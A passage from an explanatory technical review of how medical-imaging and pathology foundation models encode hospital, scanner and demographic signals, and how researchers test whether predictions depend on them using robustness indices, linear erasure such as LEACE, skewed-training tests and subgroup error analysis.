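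BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

None of the 20 encoders in PathoROB was fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, cites scores ranging from 0.463 to 0.877 and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. Correcting the stain colours and adjusting the vectors afterwards reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

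### Raising the index by fine-tuning

Another remedy is to train the encoder further, so that the same tissue gets similar vectors whatever the stain or scanner. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) did this to ten encoders and raised their mean robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Every encoder improved. Phikon-v2 went from 0.47 to 0.81, and Virchow2, which had less room to improve, went from 0.86 to 0.92.

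In their Camelyon example, they used a clustering algorithm to group Phikon-v2's vectors for slides from five hospitals that the fine-tuning had not included. They then measured how well the groups matched hospital and tumour status with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. After fine-tuning, the index fell from 0.46 to 0.01 for hospital and rose from 0.00 to 0.67 for tumour status.

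The obvious worry is that forcing vectors together erases biology along with the stain, so Filiot and colleagues also ran three collections of ordinary tasks:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEST | correlation of predicted with measured gene activity | 0.398 | 0.411 |
| Patho-Bench | average score on 63 slide-level tasks | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| THUNDER | sum of ranks on six kinds of tile-level task (lower is better) | 62 | 49 |

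H0-mini did slightly worse on THUNDER, and GenBio-PathFM did slightly worse on HEST. The abstract reports a 43% increase in overall performance, but that figure matches the average fall in the encoders' rank totals. Where the table gives raw scores, they rose by about 3%. Even a small gain is more than one might have expected from a procedure meant to remove information. The gain doesn't show that the encoders now work better at new hospitals, and Filiot and colleagues call the index a proxy that does not directly measure robustness on particular clinical tasks.

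Outsiders could test the two fine-tuned encoders that the team released, but could not repeat the procedure. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that as of September 2026 the preprint described neither the training data nor the objective. The paper offers a documented alternative called SPECTRA, whose training images show matching pieces of tissue under ten stains and five scanners. For each tile, the training pulls the vector of the matching tile under another stain or scanner closer, and pushes away the vectors of other tiles made with the same stain and scanner as the match. Since all the candidates share one stain and one scanner, recognising either does not help find the match.

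SPECTRA raised the index of all seven encoders tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. The researchers used the same index to decide which version of each fine-tuned encoder to keep, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. But Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.470 to 0.836, which is far too much for that choice to explain and close to what Filiot and colleagues found. Average gene-activity prediction also improved for every encoder. However, on one of PathoROB's datasets, the share of neighbours with the same cancer type fell slightly for every encoder, by 0.010 to 0.030.

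### Cameras and compression

The same thing happens in encoders for everyday photographs. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, ICCV 2025) tested 47 encoders for traces of the camera and of processing steps such as JPEG compression, most of which a person would hardly notice.

Researchers first trained linear probes to tell smartphone pictures from those taken with other cameras. They covered 90% of each picture to hide what it showed, and never used the same photographer's pictures for both training and testing. Probes on most encoders trained to match pictures with text, such as CLIP, still exceeded 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then uncovered the pictures and counted how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera. The share was 70.1% for CLIP and 52.8% for a vision transformer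 trained to classify objects. Because the pictures were uncovered, some of CLIP's figure may reflect what people photograph with their phones.

A test on 730 matched pairs of photos rules out that explanation. Ramos and colleagues photographed the same objects and scenes with a smartphone and an older digital camera, then gave each encoder one photo and had it find the other among many distractors. Every encoder did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the first photo than when they came from the other type, and some fell from nearly perfect to below 85%. In these errors, a photo of something else taken with the same type of camera was closer to the first photo in the encoder's representation than the matching photo was.

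Compression had a similar effect on classification by nearest neighbours, but the size of the effect depended on how the compression was distributed. Accuracy rose when pictures of the correct class shared the test picture's compression and fell when pictures of the other classes did. In one search that Ramos and colleagues illustrate, the number of correct results among the first ten went from four to eight in the first case and to two in the second. When compression was assigned at random, accuracy was typically only slightly below that with uniform compression. An encoder's representations can therefore contain a strong trace of compression that has little effect on accuracy unless compression is correlated with the labels.

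Encoders trained with text were the most sensitive here, but in PathoROB they were among the most robust. The two findings may be compatible. Ramos and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to a lack of strong random changes to colour and shape during training, rather than to the text, and found that adding such changes reduced the traces. Text that describes tissue and rarely mentions the scanner could well lead a pathology encoder to focus more on biology.

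### Where neighbour counts fall short

The value of k affects the robustness index more than one might expect. PathoROB finds the k that best predicts the biological class for each encoder, then uses the median of those values for all encoders. The median was 11 on Camelyon, and 61 and 71 on two other datasets. With k set to 11, most Camelyon tiles have no neighbours of the two kinds that the index counts, because all 11 neighbours match the tile in both biological class and medical centre. Grisi and colleagues found that between 10% and 46% of the tiles contributed to the index, depending on the encoder. UNI2-h's score of 0.515 is based on 13% of the tiles and Virchow2's score of 0.806 on 31%, and these may not be the same tiles.

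Their alternative searches outwards from each tile until it has found five neighbours of each kind, however far away they are. If d(SO) and d(OS) are the average distances to the two sets, the tile's margin is

(d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO))

A margin of 0.2 means that the nearest tiles of another class from the same hospital are 1.5 times as far away as the nearest tiles of the same class from another hospital. Every tile gets a margin, so the auditor can also see how many fall below zero. Virchow2 and another encoder, CONCH, both had a median of 0.20 on Camelyon, but hospital mattered at least as much as tissue for 13% of tiles with Virchow2 and 22% with CONCH. The median margin ranked encoders in much the same order as the robustness index.

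The index also depends on the mix of classes and hospitals. On a dataset with two classes and two hospitals in equal numbers, random vectors would score 0.5. One of PathoROB's datasets has six classes and three hospitals, with 500 tiles per class at each hospital. Each tile therefore has 1,000 potential SO neighbours and 2,500 potential OS neighbours, so random vectors would score 1,000 / 3,500, or 0.29. A score of 0.5 on that dataset is well above chance, and averaging it with scores from the other datasets mixes different chance levels.

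The margin also depends on how finely the biology is divided. When Grisi and colleagues grouped prostate biopsies as benign or cancerous, one of four slide encoders had a positive median margin. When they used six grades instead, none did. The second set of biopsies was larger and differently composed, which may explain part of the change. But neighbouring grades also look more alike than cancer and healthy tissue do, so smaller differences between hospitals can outweigh the differences between grades.

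The result also depends on the choice of distance. PathoROB's index uses cosine distance, which doesn't depend on the length of the vectors. If a scanner changed only their length, the index would stay the same, but a probe on the original vectors could still detect the change.

The most important limit for an audit is that a representation can have a high index and still encode the hospital. In the 500-number example, nearly all of a tile's neighbours share its tissue type, and almost 40% of them come from the other hospital. The index is therefore close to 1, yet a linear probe still identifies the hospital for 93% of tiles. A prediction layer can also learn to detect the hospital if that helps it fit its training data.

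Conversely, a linear classifier could ignore the hospital in vectors with a low index. De Jong and colleagues considered this possibility and found that logistic regression tended to misclassify the same tiles that a nearest-neighbour classifier often got wrong because of their hospital. That suggests the hospital affects both kinds of classifier, though some tiles may be hard for any method.

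## Testing whether predictions depend on the decoded variable

Probe scores and neighbour counts describe what the vectors contain, but the prediction layer may not use it. To find out whether the layer uses information about the hospital, an auditor has to change that information and see whether the predictions change. One way is to erase the information from the vectors. Another is to train the prediction layer on data where hospital and label are correlated, then test it on data where the correlation is reversed. A third is to retrain the encoder so that the vectors carry more or less of the information.

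Comparing the probe with the prediction layer's weights doesn't establish whether predictions depend on the decoded variable. Suppose an encoder gives each tile two numbers. The second is +1 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B, so a linear probe identifies the hospital without error. The stain also affects the first number, which equals the second number plus 3 for tumour or minus 3 for healthy tissue. Two prediction layers each classify a tile as tumour when its score is above zero. The plain layer's score is the first number, and the subtracting layer's score is the first number minus the second.

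| Tile | Vector | Plain layer | Subtracting layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | (4, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Tumour, hospital B | (2, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| Healthy, hospital A | (−2, 1) | −2 | −3 |
| Healthy, hospital B | (−4, −1) | −4 | −3 |

Restaining a tile from hospital B to match hospital A changes its vector by δ, here (2, 2), and so changes the score of a linear layer with weights v by v·δ. The plain layer's score rises by 2, even though that layer gives no weight to the second number, which is the one the probe reads. The subtracting layer does give that number weight, but only to cancel the stain's effect on the first number, so v·δ is 0 and the score doesn't depend on the hospital. The probe is 100% accurate in both cases.

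### Erasing the variable

An erasure test removes what a linear probe could find, passes the altered vectors to the unchanged prediction layer and compares the predictions. The simplest method is linear residualisation, which regresses the vectors on the variable and keeps only what the regression doesn't explain:

x′ = x − B(z − z̄), with B = Cov(x, z) Cov(z)⁻¹

Here z codes the tile's hospital and z̄ is its average. With two hospitals coded 0 and 1, B is the difference between their average vectors. If the example has equal numbers of all four kinds of tile, the method subtracts (1, 1) from hospital A's tiles and adds it to hospital B's. Every tumour tile becomes (3, 0) and every healthy tile becomes (−3, 0). The plain layer's scores change and the subtracting layer's do not, so the test is right about both layers. The test's drawback is that the auditor has to know the hospital of every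 tile, including new ones.

Iterative nullspace projection needs the labels only for fitting. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear probe with weights w and remove its direction from every vector:

x′ = x − w(w·x)/(w·w)

They then train a new probe on the result, remove its direction too, and repeat until no probe does better than always choosing the most common category. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

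Each round also removes any other information that lay along the removed direction. In the example, the first round removes the second number and leaves the tiles at 4, 2, −2 and −4. A's tiles now average 1 and B's −1, so a new probe still does better than guessing, and the next round removes the first number as well. The vectors now contain no information about the tumour, so both prediction layers fail, and the auditor wrongly concludes that both relied on the hospital. Each round does less damage when vectors have hundreds of numbers, but it still does some. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes only the direction between the two groups' average vectors. On word vectors, this one step hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

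*LEACE* (2023) shows exactly what a linear eraser has to achieve. For a variable that divides the data into groups, the following are equivalent:

- All the groups have the same average vector.
- Every number in the vector has zero covariance with the group labels.
- No linear predictor of the group has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, whatever convex loss one uses, including log loss.

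The third follows from the first. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction for the group's average vector. If all the groups have the same average vector, the predictor therefore can't do better than one that gives every case the same output.

The LEACE method makes the group averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance:

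x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average vector, W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which the groups' averages then differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, this works out as

x′ = x − δ · [w·(x − μ)] / (w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is now the difference between the two groups' average vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the vectors. The weights w are those of a least-squares probe, up to scale. LEACE therefore uses a probe to estimate how far a vector leans towards one group, and subtracts the matching share of the difference between the groups. In the example, w reads only the second number, and every tumour tile becomes (3, 0) without anyone having to supply its hospital.

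The guarantee holds for the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to vectors of celebrity photographs and tried to recover the erased attributes, such as high cheekbones. On the fitting data, a linear probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5, as the guarantee requires, so that score doesn't show whether erasure worked on other data. On new people, the AUROC averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder.

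The classifier has to stay fixed during the test, because refitting it shows what can still be predicted from the information left after erasure rather than what the original classifier relied on. *LEACE* used the language model BERT's vectors for short biographies to predict people's professions, and measured the gap between men and women in the share of each profession's members who were correctly identified. With the classifier fixed, erasing gender from the vectors reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158.

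### Amnesic probing and its controls

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to compare what a probe can decode with what a model uses. They took BERT's final vectors for words in a sentence, erased one grammatical property with iterative nullspace projection, and used BERT's prediction layer to predict each word from the edited vectors. The input included the words themselves, so accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

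| Property erased | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

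Almost any change to a vector can harm the predictions, so the control is to remove the same number of directions at random. Erasing a variable must do more harm than this control to count as evidence that the network uses the variable. Erasing part of speech clearly does more harm. Grammatical relations are harder to judge, because removing any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions destroys nearly all the information in a vector.

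Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but unused. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing this information doesn't harm the model's predictions. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can decode accurately.

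That conclusion applies only to the layer and the kind of input tested. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, so that BERT had to guess them from context, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while the random control lowered it by only 0.4. The model may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer in the last one.

To check whether erasure removed more than the intended property, Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct value of the erased property and trained the prediction layer to use it. Accuracy recovered almost fully for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%, so erasing those relations must have also removed other useful information.

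The random control removes as many directions as erasure does, but it doesn't match the amount of variation removed. In a 768-dimensional space, a random direction accounts for 1/768 of the variation on average, while a direction that separates hospitals could easily account for far more. A stricter control would remove random directions until the vectors had moved as far as erasure moved them.

The choice of eraser can also change the result. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 classes, iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and harmed BERT's predictions most at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. In LLaMA 7B, a larger language model, erasing part of speech at every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an eraser that ignores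 correlations between dimensions. Random erasure left the loss at 0.69. Part of speech evidently matters to the model, but the cruder eraser would have greatly exaggerated its importance.

### Reversing the correlation between hospital and label

Erasure requires a trained prediction layer, which a laboratory that has just downloaded an encoder doesn't have yet. The laboratory can still test how easily a new layer would learn to rely on the hospital. It trains a layer on data in which hospital and label are correlated to a chosen degree, then tests it on data with the correlation reversed. A layer that relies on tissue should do about equally well however strong the correlation was in training, while one that relies on the hospital will get most tiles wrong.

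Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, ran this test on nine pathology encoders available in November 2024. They first trained linear probes to identify where tiles came from, with no patient's tiles in both the training and test sets. Accuracy was above 90% for most encoders on lung cancer slides from five sources, and almost perfect on lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals. After standard methods were used to even out the stain colours, accuracy for most encoders was still above 80% on the lung slides and above 97% on the lymph-node slides. Newer encoders, which generally do better on diagnostic tasks, tended to encode the site more strongly.

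For the reversal test, they trained linear classifiers to tell tumour from normal tissue in the lymph-node slides. The four training sets were all the same size:

| | Tumour, Radboud | Normal, Radboud | Tumour, Utrecht | Normal, Utrecht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Mild skew | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Strong skew | 12,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
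| Full alignment | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Test set | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

Accuracy was above 90% after balanced training and dropped considerably with the strong skew. With full alignment it fell below the 50% expected from guessing, and below 20% for some encoders. A classifier can only score that low by systematically labelling Radboud's normal tiles as tumour and Utrecht's tumour tiles as normal, so the predictions depended on the hospital. Correcting the stain colours improved accuracy with the skewed training sets, but accuracy with full alignment stayed below chance.

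Full alignment is a hard test because nothing in the training data shows whether the tissue or the hospital is the right cue. The strong skew is more informative because the classifiers still partly relied on the hospital shortcut, even though 5,000 of the 30,000 tiles contradicted it. The exact accuracies are uncertain because the whole test set came from four slides, each contributing 2,500 tiles. Kömen and colleagues repeated the training five times on the same tiles, so the repeats don't show how much the results would vary with other slides. They acknowledge that unrecorded biological differences may contribute to the site signatures.

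Newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow were somewhat more robust to the mild and strong skews than older ones such as Ciga, even though the newer encoders generally had stronger site signatures. Ranking encoders by how poorly a probe identifies the hospital would therefore tend to place older, less robust encoders higher.

Two imaginary encoders show how this can happen. One represents tissue as ±3 and hospital as ±1, and the other represents tissue as ±1 and hospital as ±3. Linear probes decode both variables perfectly from either encoder. Suppose all the tumours in the training data come from hospital A and all the healthy tiles from hospital B. A linear classifier with the usual penalty, trained on the raw numbers, weights tissue and hospital in the ratio 3 to 1 for the first encoder and 1 to 3 for the second. If a positive score means tumour, a tumour tile from B scores 3 × 3 − 1 × 1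 = 8 with the first encoder and 1 × 1 − 3 × 3 = −8 with the second. On test data where the tumours come from B and the healthy tiles from A, the first classifier gets every tile right and the second gets every tile wrong.

The probe score does not measure how prominent the hospital signal is compared with the tissue signal. Kömen and colleagues suggest that classifiers tend to use the most readily available features, and found that the hospital signature was very available. For UNI and Phikon, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the hospital almost as well from the ten directions of greatest variation as from the full vector. Kömen and colleagues do not establish why the newer encoders are steadier. They later built the skewed-training test into PathoROB, alongside the robustness index.

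### Changing how strongly the encoder carries the attribute

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, intervened earlier, while training the encoder. They gave a chest X-ray network two prediction layers, one for a disease and one for the patient's age. Each layer's errors produce a correction (a gradient) that adjusts the encoder to improve that layer's predictions. Multiplying the age layer's correction by a positive number makes the encoder represent age more clearly, and a negative number makes it represent age less clearly.

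Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks, five for each of 25 multipliers, to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They then froze each encoder and trained a predictor of age on its output, so a larger error meant weaker encoding of age. They measured unfairness by how much the disease layer's true-positive and false-positive rates varied with age. They take a negative rank correlation between the age error and unfairness as the sign of a shortcut, because it means that networks that encode age less tend to be fairer.

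In the original data the correlation was −0.224. Removing patients so that those with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without strengthened it to −0.668, and balancing the ages made it non-significant (0.116). Strong encoding was therefore harmful only when age and disease were correlated in training. Among networks that predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and by 47% after skewed training, so the age score alone would not have distinguished them.

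Shortcut testing also suggested that race acted as a shortcut in detecting an enlarged heart, and some networks were fairer than the baseline without losing accuracy. In a skin-disease classifier, age did not appear to act as a shortcut. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne varied greatly with age, but the correlation was only −0.177 and not significant. Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortcut caused the unfairness. They may be right, but −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, so the result doesn't rule out a weak shortcut.

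The method requires training many networks, so an auditor can't apply it to an encoder whose training can't be repeated. It also assumes that the age correction changes little besides age, but an encoder trained to remove age information may also lose signs of disease that are common in older people.

#### Removing the hospital from a frozen encoder's vectors

The same reversed correction can work with a downloaded encoder if it is applied to a small network placed after the encoder. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, trains such an adapter together with a disease classifier and a hospital classifier. Training adjusts the adapter to reduce the disease classifier's error and increase the hospital classifier's error. Zhang reports that this made hospitals much harder to predict while maintaining or improving disease classification,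 particularly on data from outside the training domain.

*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025), a related preprint, reports results for distinguishing two types of breast cancer in 4,029 tiles from four hospitals. For the encoder UNI2-h, the hospital AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.51, while disease accuracy stayed at 0.92. For Phikon-v2, the hospital AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.76, and disease accuracy went from 0.87 to 0.86.

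These results show that a classifier can tell the cancers apart with much less information about the hospital. They don't show that a classifier trained on the original vectors was ignoring the hospital, because the disease classifier was retrained along with the adapter. It is also unclear whether the 0.51 comes from the hospital classifier that the adapter was trained against or from a new one fitted to the finished vectors. For the encoder MUSK, the hospital AUROC was 0.50 in every fold, as it would be if the classifier gave every input the same output. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a newly trained classifier could often still recover an attribute that adversarial training seemed to have hidden. A new probe tested on new patients would show whether the hospital can still be recovered from the finished vectors.

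### When an internal signal and the answer disagree

The distinction between encoding and use also matters for models that answer questions about images. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (May 2026), Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji showed four such models pictures of people at work whose faces or bodies gave no clue to their gender, with 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations. The models mostly avoided mentioning gender when asked to describe the pictures, but usually answered "male" when forced to choose. They answered "male" 88% to 97% of the time even for hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

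To measure the internal signal without training a probe, Marin-Llobet and colleagues mapped the vectors of image patches into the space of the model's word vectors. For each patch, they found the 20 nearest words on a balanced list of male and female terms and scored the patch by the balance of male and female terms among them. For florists, preschool teachers and hairdressers, the score leaned female in the middle layers and fell sharply towards the last layer, in some cases leaning male. But the models answered "male" for most of these images. Auditors would have reached opposite conclusions about which gender the model associates with the job depending on whether they examined the middle layers or the answers.

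An intervention suggests that the models use the female signal. In Qwen2-VL, Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed the direction between male and female words from the image vectors at layer 16. This lowered the share of "female" answers from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. Adding a female direction, taken from pictures of visibly male and female people, raised the share from about 22% to 100% for three occupations that the model usually called male. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

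The signal can influence the answer without determining it if the model has a strong default. If "female" needs a score above 5 and the picture contributes 2, removing that contribution makes "female" less likely, but the answer is "male" either way. This fits both findings but doesn't explain why the signal fades in the later layers. The evidence is also limited. The removal test used 20 images per occupation, so the drop from 50% to 40% for librarians is two images, and only the test that added a direction had a random control.

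### Objections to erasure, and replies

Linear erasure often leaves information that a nonlinear classifier can recover. After 35 rounds of nullspace projection, a small neural network still recovered the gender leaning of words with 85% accuracy. After LEACE, small networks recovered attributes of celebrity photographs with an average AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903. Kim and colleagues could still decode sex from chest X-rays after linear residualisation.

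This matters less when the prediction layer is linear. If the layer is nonlinear, unchanged predictions after linear erasure are not enough to show that the model ignores the hospital. *Shielded Representations* (2023) extends nullspace projection by training a neural network as the probe and moving each vector in the direction that most quickly makes the probe undecided. That protects against more kinds of classifier, but *LEACE* conjectures that no eraser can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering the erased variable without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Skewed training avoids this problem because it measures the final predictions and doesn't depend on how the encoder stores the hospital.

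Erasure can also remove information that the task needs, which can make a layer seem to depend on a variable it doesn't use. Suppose that in the first example 80% of hospital A's tiles contain tumour and 20% of B's. The hospitals' average vectors then differ partly because of the stain and partly because of the tumours, and both residualisation and LEACE remove the whole difference. Before erasure, the subtracting layer, which doesn't use the hospital, scores every tumour tile 3 and every healthy tile −3. After erasure, it scores tumour tiles 1.2 at A and 4.8 at B, and healthy tiles −4.8 at A and −1.2 at B. An auditor who saw these changes would wrongly attribute them to the layer using the hospital rather than to the erasure.

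No linear eraser with the same aim could avoid this. If tumour tiles had the same average score at both hospitals, and healthy tiles did too, A's overall average would exceed B's by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the gap between the tumour and healthy averages. Erasure makes the two hospitals' overall averages equal, so either that gap disappears or scores differ between hospitals for the same kind of tissue. He and colleagues prove this for any two-category task and attribute that are correlated. It may also explain why refitting the profession classifier brought back much of the gender gap, since erasing gender across all the biographies doesn't equalise men and women within each profession.

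He and colleagues found the same effect in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. Yet among images with the same diagnosis, the best attack could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. Residualisation made tubes easier for a neural network to detect among such images than in the original vectors.

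Their remedy is to erase the attribute within each diagnosis, which preserves the part of the difference that comes from the diagnosis itself. This reduced the loss in pneumothorax AUROC from 0.176 to 0.042, and tubes were no easier to detect within a diagnosis than after ordinary LEACE. In the 80/20 example, this method turns every tumour tile into (3.6, 0.6) and every healthy tile into (−3.6, −0.6), so the subtracting layer's scores stay at 3 and −3 and the test finds no dependence on the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues had proposed something similar, training each round's probe on examples from a single task class. The approach needs enough cases of every combination of attribute and diagnosis, which can be hard to find. Only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax were available to fit the eraser. For weakly correlated attributes of celebrity photographs, the approach reduced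 task performance slightly more than LEACE did.

Another objection is that erasure produces vectors that never occur in practice. In the first example, every erased tile has a second number of 0, halfway between the hospitals, but no real tile does. This is harmless for a linear layer, because its score at the midpoint is the average of its scores at the two hospitals. A nonlinear layer could output anything there, so its errors might provide little evidence about how it treats real slides.

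The random-direction control covers part of this problem, and LEACE reduces it by moving the vectors as little as it can. Moving a vector to where real vectors lie is better still. Adding the full difference (2, 2) to a tumour tile from B turns (2, −1) into (4, 1), which is exactly the vector of a tumour tile from A. On real data the shift will be only approximately right, and too large a shift also causes damage. In the vision-language study, one model stopped producing sensible text when Marin-Llobet and colleagues added too much of the female direction. If an archive holds scans of the same slide from several scanners, the auditor can swap one scan for another and compare the predictions without constructing any vectors.

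## Comparing encoding and use with errors across groups

Knowing whether a model depends on a patient's race or sex is not enough to tell whether it performs equally well for every group. To check for a performance gap between groups, an auditor needs the model's predictions, the correct diagnoses and each patient's group, but not a probe. The size of the gap depends heavily on which errors the auditor counts.

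### Measuring a subgroup gap

Suppose a model gives every patient a score and labels those who score above 1 as ill. In group A, scores are normally distributed around 0 for healthy patients and around 2 for ill patients, both with a standard deviation of 1. Group B's distributions are the same but shifted down by 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC within the group | 0.92 | 0.92 |
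| Ill patients detected | 84% | 69% |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 16% | 7% |

The AUROC within a group depends only on how the model ranks that group's ill patients against its healthy ones, so subtracting 0.5 from every score in the group doesn't change it. Yet the model misses 31% of ill patients in B and 16% in A. If the groups are the same size and have the same rate of illness, the shift lowers the AUROC over both groups together by only 0.006, to 0.915.

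Glocker and colleagues found such shifts in chest X-rays. For the label "no finding", a false positive is an ill patient whom the model labels healthy. On MIMIC-CXR, they set the threshold so that this happened to 20% of ill patients overall. The rate was 25% for Black patients and 17% for Asian patients, although the AUROC was 0.85 or 0.86 in every racial group. When they resampled the test images so that the groups matched in age and in how common disease was, the rates were 21% and 19%. They infer that such differences may come more from who is in the test set than from the model. Even if that explains the gap, the model would still wrongly label as healthy a larger share of the Black patients who come to that hospital. For fluid around the lungs in the CheXpert images, resampling did not close the gap. The model detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

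#### Calibration and base rates

A model is calibrated for a group if its predicted risks are accurate for that group, so that about 30% of the group's patients with a predicted risk of 30% are ill. Calibration can conflict with equal error rates when the groups have different base rates of illness.

Suppose a model detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in each of two groups, but 40% of the first group are ill and only 10% of the second. Among 1,000 patients in the first group, it flags 320 ill and 60 healthy people, so 84% of its alarms are correct. Among 1,000 in the second, it flags 80 ill and 90 healthy people, so 47% are correct. If every alarm comes with the same probability of illness, that probability is wrong for at least one group. If alarms instead come with a probability of 84% in the first group and 47% in the second, a doctor who acts only on probabilities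 above 50% will ignore every alarm in the second group, and the error rates will no longer be equal.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports this trade-off in trained networks. Among those that predicted "no finding", a smaller gap in error rates went with a larger gap in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. AUROC does not measure calibration. Sourget and colleagues found that two of their encoders, MedCLIP and CheXzero, gave nearly every X-ray a probability close to 0.5, yet their AUROCs averaged 0.83 and 0.78.

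#### Small groups

Gaps are also easy to overestimate. If four groups have the same true AUROC and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the highest estimate will exceed the lowest by about 0.04 on average, compared with about 0.02 for two groups. A gap between the best and worst of several groups can't be negative, so an ordinary bootstrap interval around it will nearly always exclude zero, even when the groups don't differ. Shuffling the group labels among patients and recomputing the gap shows how large a gap chance alone produces.

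Some published intervals are implausibly narrow. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the rate of missed cases of multiple nodules differed between women and men by 24.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. With only 102 images with multiple nodules, sampling error alone would put the margin of error well above ±10 points, even if women and men were equally represented.

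### Encoding, dependence and gaps on the same X-rays

In June 2026, Kim and colleagues published a study that measures encoding, dependence and subgroup gaps on the same vectors. They used 230,697 frontal chest X-rays of 60,518 patients at one Boston hospital. A program extracted ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, from the radiologists' reports. The 24 attributes, taken from hospital records, were age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 medical conditions. The main analysis covered six encoders whose training data did not overlap with these X-rays, giving 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and encoder (24 × 10 × 6). Kim and colleagues used three other encoders, whose training data did overlap, only in the analyses of encoding and gaps and in one side check.

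For each combination, they removed the attribute from the vectors by linear residualisation, trained a new classifier for the finding and recorded the drop in AUROC, which they call the dependence.

| Attribute | Probe AUROC | Average association with the findings | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.24 | 0.0015 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
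| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.38 | 0.018 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.35 | 0.011 |
| Asthma | 0.636 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to decode, but removing it barely reduced performance. Removing heart failure reduced performance the most, although it was harder to decode than sex or race. Race ranked 14th of the 24 attributes by how much performance depended on them.

#### What the odds ratios explain

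The association column gives the absolute value of the log odds ratio, averaged over the ten findings. Suppose 40% of patients with heart failure have fluid around the lungs, compared with 20% of other patients. The odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the odds ratio is 2.67 and its natural logarithm is 0.98. A logarithm of 0 means no association.

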